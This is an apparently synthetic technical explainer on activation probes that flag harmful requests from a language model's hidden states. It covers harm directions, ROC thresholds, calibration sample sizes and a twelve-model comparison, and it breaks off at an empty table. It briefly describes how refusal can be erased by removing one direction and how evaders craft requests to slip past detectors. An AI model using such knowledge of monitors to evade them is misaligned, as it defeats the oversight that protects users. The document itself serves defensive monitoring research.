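# Detecting harmful requests from a language model's hidden states: harm directions, ROC thresholds and entanglement with benign requests

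## How a hidden state is turned into a harm score

Before a large language model starts its reply, it turns the user's request into long lists of numbers. On average, these numbers differ between harmful requests and ordinary ones. An activation-based harm detector reduces them to a single score and flags the request when the score passes a threshold. Developers want such detectors because some people get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the work behind detectors that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to find requests for help with cyber-attacks.

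Such a detector is built around a small classifier called an activation probe. A harm direction is an axis along which harmful requests score higher, and several harm directions together span a harmfulness subspace. "Forbidden subspace" describes the same space but is not an established term.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed reading concepts such as honesty from a model by multiplying its internal state by a "reading vector". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found in 13 open chat models that erasing one direction stopped the models from refusing. They computed this direction from average internal states on harmful and harmless instructions.

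### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it twice. First, an attention step adds information from that token and the tokens before it. Then a small neural network adds the result of a computation on that token's vector alone. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because the layers add to it and never overwrite it. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation.

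*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) studies models including Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. A 20-token request produces 20 × 16 × 2,048 = 655,360 numbers in that model, which a detector has to reduce to a single harm score.

Researchers read the hidden state at different points in the model. Llorente-Saguer takes the residual stream as it leaves each layer. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, use the output of the attention step instead, after trying both on Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on held-out requests was nearly the same (0.90 for the attention output, 0.89 for the residual stream), but on data unlike the training set the attention output was somewhat more accurate (0.65 against 0.60). Below, "hidden state" can refer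 to either.

A probe adds little computation because it works on numbers that the language model has to compute anyway. For one direction in Llama-3.2-1B, it needs 2,048 multiplications and a sum. Llorente-Saguer puts the added time at about 4 milliseconds. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every request with a second language model can double the cost of serving it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) note in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that such a probe also finishes before the first token of the reply. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can build one.

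### Building the score along one direction

The builder starts with labelled requests. A common choice is 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection of blunt harmful instructions, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Both Llorente-Saguer and Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, use this set. The model processes each request, and the builder stores the hidden states.

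The choice of requests matters because the method picks up any difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to harm. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every AdvBench request ends in a punctuation mark, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca requests do, so a classifier given only the final character can separate the two sets almost perfectly. Both authors therefore strip the final punctuation, but larger differences in subject and vocabulary remain.

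The next step is to choose a layer. Kramár and colleagues take one from the middle of the model. Schwarz tries every layer and keeps the one whose scores best rank harmful requests above benign ones in a labelled batch not used to fit the direction. This was layer 10 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 31, and layer 47 for the larger Qwen 2.5 32B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 63.

A request has many tokens, each with its own hidden state, so a pooling rule is needed to reduce them to one vector. Three rules are common, which are to keep only the last token's hidden state, average over all tokens, or take the maximum of each coordinate. The maximum can combine coordinates from different tokens. If a request has two tokens with hidden states (1, 5) and (4, 2), the last-token rule gives (4, 2), the mean gives (2.5, 3.5), and the maximum gives (4, 5), with the 4 from the second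 token and the 5 from the first.

Each rule has a weakness. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hidden state in the middle of a request contains nothing about the words that follow. Mishra and colleagues explain that a last-token reading can therefore represent the whole request only if it is taken at the final token of the user's instruction or later. The later positions include a few fixed tokens from the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. Averaging uses every token but dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single alarming word can determine the score.

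With a layer and a pooling rule fixed, each request x has one vector h(x). The builder averages these vectors over the harmful requests to get μ_harm and over the harmless ones to get μ_benign, subtracts, and divides by the length of the result:

v = (μ_harm − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harm − μ_benign‖

The double bars stand for length, so v is a vector of length one that points from the average harmless request towards the average harmful one. The projection score of a new request is its dot product with v:

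s(x) = v·h(x)

In a toy model with three-number hidden states, let μ_benign = (1, 0, 2) and μ_harm = (4, 4, 2). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The average harmless request scores 0.6 and the average harmful one 5.6. A new request with hidden state (2, 3, 9) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6, slightly on the harmful side of the midpoint, 3.1. Its third number is far from the 2 in both averages, but it doesn't affect the score because the two class means do not differ there.

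The vector v has length one, but Schwarz leaves h(x) at its original length, as in the formula above, so a request whose hidden state is longer in the same direction gets a higher score. The score has no natural zero, and its scale doesn't carry over from one model to another, so 3.6 may be high in one model and ordinary in another. Each detector therefore needs its own fitted threshold.

The difference of means is a reasonable choice of direction because it takes very little computation and, as Llorente-Saguer notes, coincides with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical statistical optimum, when both classes scatter by the same amount in every direction. Real hidden states do not scatter this evenly, so many builders fit the direction by logistic regression or another optimiser, which can give less weight to noisy coordinates. The scoring step is the same apart from a constant.

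A harm direction is specific to a model, a layer, a pooling rule and an input format, and a direction fitted under one set of choices is not guaranteed to work under another. Llorente-Saguer tested the effect of the pooling rule on four small instruction-tuned models by computing two harm directions from the same layer and the same templated requests, one using the maximum over tokens and the other using the last token. The two directions were about 73° apart on average. Identical directions would be 0° apart and unrelated ones near 90°, so the two had rather little in common, yet each was still good at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones.

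### Several directions at once

Different kinds of harm, such as weapons, fraud and racial hatred, need not lie along a single axis. Shah and colleagues trained 55 probes, one for each category of harm, and stacked the probes' direction vectors into a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular axes that account for most of these vectors. Their harmfulness subspace is the space that the 55 directions span.

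To score a request against such a subspace, one can collect k perpendicular unit vectors that span it as the columns of a matrix U and compute

‖Uᵀ(h − μ)‖²

The harm score is the squared length of Uᵀ(h − μ), where h is the request's hidden state, the columns of U are k perpendicular axes, and μ is a reference point, such as the mean hidden state of harmless requests. This squared length is the sum of the squared projections of h − μ onto the k axes. The axes are perpendicular because, if two of the raw harm directions nearly coincided, projecting onto both would count their common part twice. With a single direction and no squaring, subtracting μ shifts every score by the same constant, so the choice of μ doesn't affect how requests are ranked. Once the projections are squared, a different μ can change the ranking.

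Dividing the unnormalised score by ‖h − μ‖² gives the share of the displacement's squared length that lies inside the subspace, a number between 0 and 1. If h − μ = (2, 2, 1) and U spans the last two of three axes, the total squared length is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, the part inside the subspace is 4 + 1 = 5, and the share is 5/9, or about 0.56. Doubling the displacement to (4, 4, 2) raises the unnormalised score from 5 to 20 but leaves the share at 5/9. The share depends only on the displacement's direction, while the unnormalised score also grows with its length.

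A share of 5/9 is not large in this toy case. A displacement in a random direction has an average share of k/d inside a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, which here is 2/3. With ten harm directions in the 2,048 dimensions of Llama-3.2-1B, that average is only about 0.5%, so a share of 5/9 would be very large. Real hidden states are not random, so k/d is a rough baseline at best, but a share is hard to interpret without a baseline.

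Squaring makes the subspace score lose the sign of the displacement. The displacement (2, −2, −1) also has squared length 9, with 5 inside the subspace, so it gets the same share of 5/9 even though it points exactly the opposite way within the subspace. Suppose harm lies along (0, 2, 1), which scaled to length one is v = (0, 2, 1)/√5. The single-direction score v·(h − μ) is then about +2.24 for the first displacement and −2.24 for the second, so a threshold at zero flags the first and passes the second. The subspace score is the same for both, and would be even with k = 1.

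The squared projection is only one way for a detector to use several directions. Shah and colleagues instead run all 55 probes and take the highest output. This keeps each probe's sign, and a request that looks harmful in just one category still raises the combined score.

### Error rates and the ROC curve

The detector flags a request x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Operators choose τ using a calibration set of labelled requests set aside for this purpose.

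The choice of threshold determines two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Schwarz calls the FPR the false-block rate, because in a deployed system each false positive leaves a legitimate user without an answer. An FPR of 1% means that the detector flags one in every hundred harmless requests. If harmful requests are rare, most of the flagged requests can still be harmless.

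Lowering τ can only add flags, so neither TPR nor FPR can fall. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as τ varies. It runs from the corner where the detector flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A good detector's curve climbs steeply at the start because the detector catches most harmful requests before it begins to flag harmless ones. Each point on the curve is an operating point, and a deployed detector runs at one of them.

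The area under the curve, AUROC, summarizes the ROC curve in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still have a badly chosen threshold. It also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that flag half of all harmless requests.

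### Two meanings of entanglement

Researchers say that harmful and benign requests are entangled, and they can mean either of two things.

Harmless requests also differ from one another, for example in how much they concern computer security, and these differences correspond to directions in the hidden states. If such a direction is not perpendicular to v, harmless content adds to the harm score. The usual measure of this geometric overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. For a direction and a whole subspace, the measure is the fraction of the direction that lies in the subspace.

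*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports such measurements, though against other safety-related directions rather than benign ones. In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, 0.18 of the harm direction lay inside a subspace for moral concepts, against a chance level √(k/d) of about 0.04. The harm direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction, which is close to perpendicular but still well above chance, since two unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

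Score overlap means that harmful and harmless requests get scores in the same range. Schwarz uses "entanglement" in this sense, and measures it by taking the interval that holds the middle 80% of harmful scores and the corresponding interval for harmless scores, then dividing the length of their intersection by the length of their union.

Neither implies the other, as two constructed cases show. In both, each hidden state has two numbers and the difference of means gives v = (1, 0), so the score is the hidden state's first number.

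| | Geometric overlap only | Score overlap only |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless hidden states | (0, 0), (3, 4) | (1, 10), (1, −10), (−1, 10), (−1, −10) |
| Harmful hidden states | (8, 0), (11, 4) | (2, 10), (2, −10), (0, 10), (0, −10) |
| Main direction of harmless variation | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Its cosine with v | 0.6 | 0 |
| Harmless scores | 0 and 3 | −1 and 1 |
| Harmful scores | 8 and 11 | 0 and 2 |
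| AUROC | 1 | 0.75 |

In the left-hand case, harmless content affects the score, since moving along the benign direction raises it from 0 to 3. The harmful requests score so much higher that any threshold between 3 and 8 still separates them from the harmless ones. The effect is still a risk, because a harmless request with four times as much of the same content would have hidden state (12, 16) and score 12, above both harmful requests.

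In the right-hand case, the main benign direction is perpendicular to v and contributes nothing to the scores, so removing it from the hidden states would not change them. The two classes overlap because they lie only one unit apart along v, while each scatters by one unit either way. A threshold of 1.5 misses half the harmful requests, while a threshold of −0.5 catches them all but also flags half the harmless ones.

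Llorente-Saguer found the harm direction v at about 82° to the main axis of variation among harmless requests, averaged over 12 small models. That rules out one large source of leakage into the harm score, but harmless requests still scatter along v, which can itself be seen as a minor benign direction. How many of them score above a given threshold depends on their total scatter along v, which can be measured only by scoring actual harmless requests.

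## Setting the threshold with a ROC curve: a worked example

To run a detector, an operator has to pick one point on its ROC curve. In the made-up example below, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful requests score 2. Both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Real scores rarely follow such simple distributions, but these allow exact calculation.

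Let Φ(z) be the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. A threshold τ then gives

FPR = 1 − Φ(τ)

TPR = 1 − Φ(τ − 2)

The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. The difference between their scores is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921.

### Three rules for choosing the threshold

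One common rule is to choose the threshold that maximises J = TPR − FPR, an index W. J. Youden suggested in 1950, according to *Novel Tools for Single Comparative and Unified Evaluation*, a paper on medical tests. On the ROC graph, J is the vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal that random guessing would produce. J peaks where the two bell curves cross, which in the example is halfway between the means, at τ = 1. At that threshold, the detector catches 84% of harmful requests and flags 16% of harmless ones.

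An operator more worried about misses might instead insist on catching 95% of harmful requests. Five percent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so the threshold has to be 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, which gives an FPR of 36%.

The third rule limits the FPR. To flag at most 1% of harmless requests, the operator sets τ = 2.33, and the TPR drops to 37%. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, call this the Neyman-Pearson criterion, which selects the detector with the highest TPR among those that stay within a limit on the FPR.

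### What each rule assumes about costs

Each rule contains an assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett give the expected cost of a detector as

cost per request = π · (1 − TPR) · c_miss + (1 − π) · FPR · c_alarm

Here π is the prevalence, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, and c_miss and c_alarm are the costs of one missed harmful request and one false alarm. It pays to keep lowering the threshold until the slope of the ROC curve has fallen to

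(1 − π) · c_alarm / (π · c_miss)

The slope at a threshold τ is the height of the harmful bell curve at τ divided by the height of the harmless one, which in the example equals e^(2τ − 2). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for τ gives the cost-weighted threshold:

τ = 1 + ½ · ln[(1 − π) · c_alarm / (π · c_miss)]

Youden's threshold of 1 is the special case in which the logarithm is zero. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a study of mental-health questionnaires, notes that Youden's index treats the two error rates as equally important. If half of all requests are harmful, this treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, it treats one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms. At that prevalence, the 95% TPR rule is optimal only if a miss is as bad as about 36,000 false alarms, and the 1% FPR rule only if it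 is as bad as about 700.

Suppose the operator thinks that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The formula then gives τ = 2.15, with a TPR of 44% and an FPR of 1.6%. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 1,000, the errors add up to about 71,700 per million requests, 100 of them harmful. The 1% FPR rule gives a slightly higher total of 72,800. With no detector, the total is 100,000, because all 100 harmful requests are missed. Youden's threshold gives about 174,500, so under these assumptions the operator would do better with no detector than with that threshold.

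Provost and Fawcett stress that misclassification costs and prevalence are seldom known precisely and often change, which is a reason to keep the whole ROC curve and not just one point on it. This uncertainty also explains much of the appeal of a fixed FPR. The operator needs no estimate of prevalence and can set the threshold using only harmless requests, which are plentiful. A fixed TPR requires harmful requests that resemble future ones, and people trying to evade a detector have a strong incentive to make theirs look different.

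### The same thresholds on same-topic requests

Now suppose the harmless requests cover the same topics as the harmful ones. They might include security questions from people who maintain the systems they ask about. Suppose their scores average 1, again with a standard deviation of 1. The harmful requests are the same, so the TPR at each threshold is unchanged, but the false-positive rates rise steeply and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

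| Rule | Threshold | TPR | FPR, original harmless requests | FPR, same-topic harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Catch 95% of harmful requests | 0.355 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Flag 1% of harmless requests | 2.33 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, prevalence 1 in 10,000 | 2.15 | 0.44 | 0.016 | 0.12 |

The threshold that should flag 1% of harmless requests now flags 9% of them. The detector hasn't changed, but the threshold was correct for one population of harmless requests, and the operator has applied it to another whose scores overlap more with those of harmful requests. Schwarz tested real probes this way, applying the same thresholds to same-topic requests.

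The operator can recalibrate on same-topic requests. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings the FPR back to 1%, but the TPR falls from 37% to 9% because moving the threshold doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups' scores. Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease have a similar problem. *Cut‐points and gray zones* describes results in the overlapping range as indeterminate and needing further testing. A detector could likewise send a middle band of scores to a slower check.

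An overall FPR can also hide the problem. At τ = 2.33, the detector flags 9% of same-topic harmless requests, but if these are one in 100 harmless requests, the overall FPR rises only from 1% to about 1.08%. Error rates therefore need separate intervals for each category of request.

### Separate data for fitting, layer choice, calibration and testing

The builder of a detector has to estimate real score distributions from samples and makes several choices based on data. Each choice makes the detector seem to perform better on the data used for that choice than it will on new data.

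The effect is largest for the direction itself. In another constructed case, hidden states have 2,048 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the true class means are 2 units apart. The builder fits a difference of means on 100 requests per class. Sampling noise adds a variance of 2/100 to each coordinate of that difference, so its expected squared length is 4 + 2,048 × 0.02 ≈ 45, and its length is about 6.7. Along the fitted direction, the two groups of training requests are 6.7 units apart on average, but new requests are only about 4/6.7 ≈ 0.6 units apart. A threshold halfway between the training groups would separate the training requests almost perfectly but do little better than guessing on new ones. The bias is smaller with real hidden states, because their noise is not spread evenly over all coordinates, but the training requests still look better separated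 than new ones.

Choosing a layer adds a smaller bias. If a builder compares 32 layers and keeps the best, part of its lead is probably luck on the requests used for the comparison. Choosing a threshold has the same problem. The threshold is chosen so that the FPR on the calibration set meets the target, so meeting it there isn't evidence that the target will hold on other requests. The safe order is to train, validate, freeze the scoring function, calibrate on separate legitimate examples, and then deploy, as *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recommends for text classifiers. Any later change to the model requires recalibration.

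Published results do not always use a threshold fixed before testing. Llorente-Saguer keeps separate requests for fitting, layer choice and evaluation, but reads the TPR at 1% FPR off the evaluation set's own ROC curve. This is reasonable for comparing directions, but the result is not quite what an operator would get, because an operator has to fix the threshold before seeing the test requests.

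Separate sets must also contain different requests. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one public dataset also appeared in its training data. When Gao repeated the evaluation on the other 762, the activation probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.934 on the full test set, so the overlap does not seem to have inflated the AUROC in this case.

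### How many harmless requests a low FPR needs

Even with clean data, a threshold that meets the target on a calibration set may not meet it in use. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using the same two distributions as the example above. They drew 1,000 scores, about half of them harmless, and chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Over 1,000 repetitions, only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing the threshold by cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several splits of the data, did no better. Both methods estimate the threshold from a sample, and such an estimate is too low about as often as it is too high.

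An operator who wants more confidence than a coin toss has to set the threshold higher, and Tong and colleagues show how much higher. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless requests exceed. The operator collects n independent harmless requests and puts the threshold at the highest of their scores. The true FPR can be above α only if this highest score is below q, which means that all n scores are below q. Each one is below q with probability 1 − α, so all of them are with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that risk down to δ, the operator needs

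(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For an FPR of at most 1% with 95% confidence, α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The right-hand side is 2.9957/0.01005 = 298.1, so the operator needs 299 harmless requests. For an FPR of at most 0.1%, it is 2.9957/0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the operator needs 2,995. At 95% confidence, 3/α is a good approximation of the number needed. These results hold whatever the shape of the score distribution.

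These numbers are minimums, and an operator who has only the minimum will miss more harmful requests. In the constructed example, the highest of 299 harmless scores is typically about 2.83, where the TPR is only 20%, compared with 37% at the exact 1% threshold. More calibration data allows a lower threshold. With 1,000 harmless requests, about ten should score above q, and the chance that four or fewer do is 2.9%, so the fifth-highest score is a safe threshold. The chance that five or fewer do is 6.6%, which is too high to use the sixth-highest score. The fifth-highest score gives an expected FPR of about 0.5% and a TPR of 28%.

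Gao applies the same reasoning to activation probes. One test, on recognising high-stakes requests, had only 69 negative requests for calibration, so the only threshold available for a 5% FPR target was the highest of their scores. A monitor that combined hidden states with text features had an AUROC of 0.957, but at that threshold it caught only 64% of the high-stakes requests. Its FPR on the test set was 0.7%, far below the permitted 5%.

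In another of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether a browser agent would fail at its task, with an AUROC of 0.874. The calibration data contained only 23 independent negative cases, but a target false-alarm rate of 5% needs 59 and a target of 10% needs 29, so Gao set no threshold. Without a threshold the probe raised no false alarms, and Gao did not count this as a success.

Some researchers nonetheless use smaller sets. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 clean examples to set the threshold of a tampered-reasoning detector, with a target FPR of 5%. The detector uses the model's uncertainty and its changing answers, not its hidden states, but the arithmetic is the same. Even if the threshold were the highest of the 50 scores, there would be a 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7% chance that the true FPR exceeds 5%. The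 paper's threshold is the 95% quantile of those scores, which is lower and therefore riskier.

A weaker guarantee needs fewer requests. Bista and colleagues use conformal calibration, which flags a request with score s only if

(1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This keeps the FPR at or below α on average over possible calibration sets, and 99 harmless requests are enough for a 1% target. But with 99 requests, the probability that the true FPR exceeds 1% can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. Bista and colleagues measured how much the FPR varied for a classifier that detects phishing and spam emails. The mean FPR was 0.6% whether they calibrated on 100 emails or 1,000, but the standard deviation fell from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples. *IdeaLens* (2026), a detector of AI-generated ideas in writing, uses a stricter rule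 of thumb and sets a threshold only where the calibration data is expected to contain at least 25 false positives. For a 1% FPR, that means at least 2,500 harmless examples.

All these counts are of independent requests, so a hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a hundred different questions. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives the same figure of 299 for factory inspection, provided the units are representative as well as effectively independent.

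A representative sample is harder to get than a large one, and adding more cases from the wrong population doesn't make a sample representative. In a third test, Gao used 100 negative cases to calibrate a probe that predicts whether an agent will obey instructions an attacker has planted in its data. The threshold for a 10% target had a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.9% on the FPR, but the FPR on the test cases was 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

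The FPR per task can be much higher than the FPR per check. If a detector checks an agent at each of ten steps, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An operator who wants to limit interrupted tasks should therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest score within each task.

### When harmful requests are rare

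Even an FPR of 1% can make most flags false when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. The detector flags 80 harmful requests and about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. With the same TPR and an FPR of 0.01%, it would flag about 100 harmless requests, and 44% of all flags would be correct.

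| | FPR 1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.8% | 44% |
| Harmless calibration requests needed for 95% confidence | 299 | 29,956 |

Accuracy doesn't reveal any of this, since a detector that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of these requests. AUROC also obscures much of it. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, a TPR of 0.8 at an FPR of 1% requires class means 3.17 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.987. The same TPR at an FPR of 0.01% requires 4.56 standard deviations and an AUROC of 0.9994. The two AUROCs are nearly identical, but the first detector produces a hundred times as many false alarms. The detector from the constructed example, with an AUROC of 0.921, would catch only about 4% of harmful requests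 at an FPR of 0.01%.

Whether 10,000 false flags are tolerable depends on whether a flag blocks the answer or only triggers a second automated check.

### Thresholds and probabilities

"Calibration" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with choosing a threshold. It can also mean converting scores into probabilities, so that about 30% of the requests given a probability of 0.3 really are harmful. With reliable probabilities, the cost-weighted rule becomes very simple. Provost and Fawcett's condition for flagging a request with probability p of being harmful is (1 − p) · c_alarm < p · c_miss, which rearranges to

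p > c_alarm / (c_alarm + c_miss)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the operator should flag anything with a probability above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

However, these probabilities depend on prevalence. In the constructed example, a score of 2.33 is 14.2 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. In a labelled set that is half harmful, a request with that score has a probability of 14.2/15.2, or 93%, of being harmful. In a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the probability is about 0.14%. A probe fitted on a balanced set will therefore give probabilities that are far too high in deployment unless the builder corrects for prevalence. The FPR of a fixed threshold doesn't depend on prevalence, because it is calculated only from harmless requests.

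Converting scores into probabilities also doesn't improve the ranking. The usual methods are temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. Neither can rank a lower-scoring request above a higher-scoring one, so they can't separate harmful and benign requests whose scores overlap.

Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and it returned only 11 distinct values. With a target FPR of 1%, a threshold chosen on validation data gave an FPR of 4.0% on the test set. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression also gave 4.0%, because the threshold still fell between the same two values. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails lowered the FPR to 0.8%, but the share of malicious emails caught fell from 94% to 88%. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned text classifier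 with 1,176 distinct scores had an FPR of 0.8% with the ordinary threshold and 0.6% with the conformal one. An activation probe also has a much finer scale of scores than Claude's 11 values, so its threshold can move in smaller steps.

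## One harm direction in twelve small models

Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 models provides the strongest evidence that one direction can separate harmful from harmless requests even in very small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the best directions had an average AUROC of 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless requests, they caught about 80% of the harmful ones.

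### Models and requests

The 12 models are three variants from each of four families: Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3.5-0.8B from Alibaba, Llama-3.2-1B from Meta and Gemma-3-1B from Google. The base model has only learned to continue text. The instruction-tuned model was trained further to answer users and refuse harmful requests. The "abliterated" model is the instruction-tuned model with the refusal direction removed from its weights. If a harm direction worked only in the instruction-tuned variants, it might just reflect their training to refuse.

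Llorente-Saguer fits each direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca requests and chooses the layer using another 50 of each. The harmful test requests are 370 from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, two other collections of harmful instructions. The harmless ones are 500 from Alpaca and 250 from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and XSTest are used only for testing. But more than half of the harmful test requests and two thirds of the harmless ones come from the same collections as the fitting data, which favours the probe.

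The main experiments feed each model the request without a chat template and take the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate over the request's tokens. Base models don't use a chat template, so omitting it lets all 12 models receive the same input.

Without the punctuation stripping described earlier, the results could have been badly misleading. The HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests were written without final punctuation, so a probe that had learned to detect full stops would score very well on AdvBench but miss most of the other harmful requests. The risk is greatest for a probe that reads only the last token of the bare request, because in AdvBench that token would be the full stop.

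### Three ways to score a request

Two of the methods compute a projection score and differ only in how they choose the direction. The difference of means, scaled to length one, is the unit vector that maximises the average gap between harmful and harmless fitting scores. Every pair of one harmful and one harmless request counts equally in that average, so widening an already large gap raises the average as much as shifting a wrongly ordered pair by the same amount to correct it.

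Soft-AUC optimisation aims at the ranking itself. The AUROC on the fitting requests jumps when a harmful–harmless pair changes order and is flat everywhere else, so an optimiser can't follow its slope. Soft-AUC replaces the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and maximises

Û(w) = (1 / (n_harm · n_benign)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ σ(w·hᵢ − w·bⱼ), with ‖w‖ = 1

Here hᵢ is the hidden state of the i-th harmful request, bⱼ is the hidden state of the j-th harmless request, and w is the direction. With 100 requests per class, the sum runs over 10,000 pairs. The optimiser starts from the difference of means and adjusts w to increase the objective for at most 300 steps, rescaling w to length one after each step.

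Suppose two harmful requests score 2 and 3 and two harmless ones score 0 and 2.5. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The soft version averages σ over the four gaps, 2, −0.5, 3 and 0.5, which gives 0.71. Because σ is about five times as steep at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 3, the optimiser's updates depend mostly on pairs that are close together or slightly in the wrong order, which are in the region where the two classes overlap.

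The third method scores a request by the angle between its hidden state and a reference direction, again using labelled examples from both classes. Unlike a projection score, the angle doesn't depend on the hidden state's length. This helped in Qwen2.5, where both projection methods fell below an AUROC of 0.80 across layers 2 to 20 while the angular method stayed above 0.95. Projection worked well again at layer 22, the layer selected for all three Qwen2.5 variants. In the other three families, projection worked well from the early layers onward, so the choice of layer mattered much less.

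### Why near-equal AUROCs hide large differences

Averaged over the 12 models, soft-AUC has an AUROC of 0.982 and detects 79.7% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. The difference of means has an AUROC of 0.975 and detects 70.6%. The two methods differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by nine percentage points in the share of harmful requests detected at that false positive rate.

The part of the ROC curve with an FPR below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under it. A detector that caught no harmful requests until its FPR passed 1%, and all of them after that, would have an AUROC of 0.99. That is higher than the soft-AUC average of 0.982, but the detector would be useless with an FPR limit of 1%.

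Part of this effect would appear even if both classes followed bell curves with equal spread, as in the earlier worked example. AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975 would then imply TPRs of 0.74 and 0.67 at a 1% false positive rate. The rest of the effect depends on the tails, especially the few harmless requests with very high scores. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, the difference of means puts the 1% threshold well inside the range of harmful scores and catches 65% of harmful requests. Soft-AUC reduces the overlap and catches 83%, while the AUROC rises only from 0.975 to 0.988.

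Soft-AUC raised the TPR by 14 to 19 percentage points in six of the models and by less than 3 in the other six, including all three Gemma-3 variants. It needs more data than the difference of means, which stopped improving at about 50 requests per class. Soft-AUC was still improving at 100.

The TPR estimates are imprecise because a few high-scoring requests determine the threshold. With 750 harmless test requests, a 1% FPR allows only seven false alarms. Soft-AUC on the abliterated Qwen2.5 has an estimated TPR of 0.718, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.455 to 0.840. Its AUROC interval is much narrower, from 0.975 to 0.986.

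### Comparison with trained safety classifiers

Llorente-Saguer also ran the same test requests through three separate language models built to classify requests as safe or unsafe, and through one rival probe. The table includes a random direction as a baseline.

| Detector | Type | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
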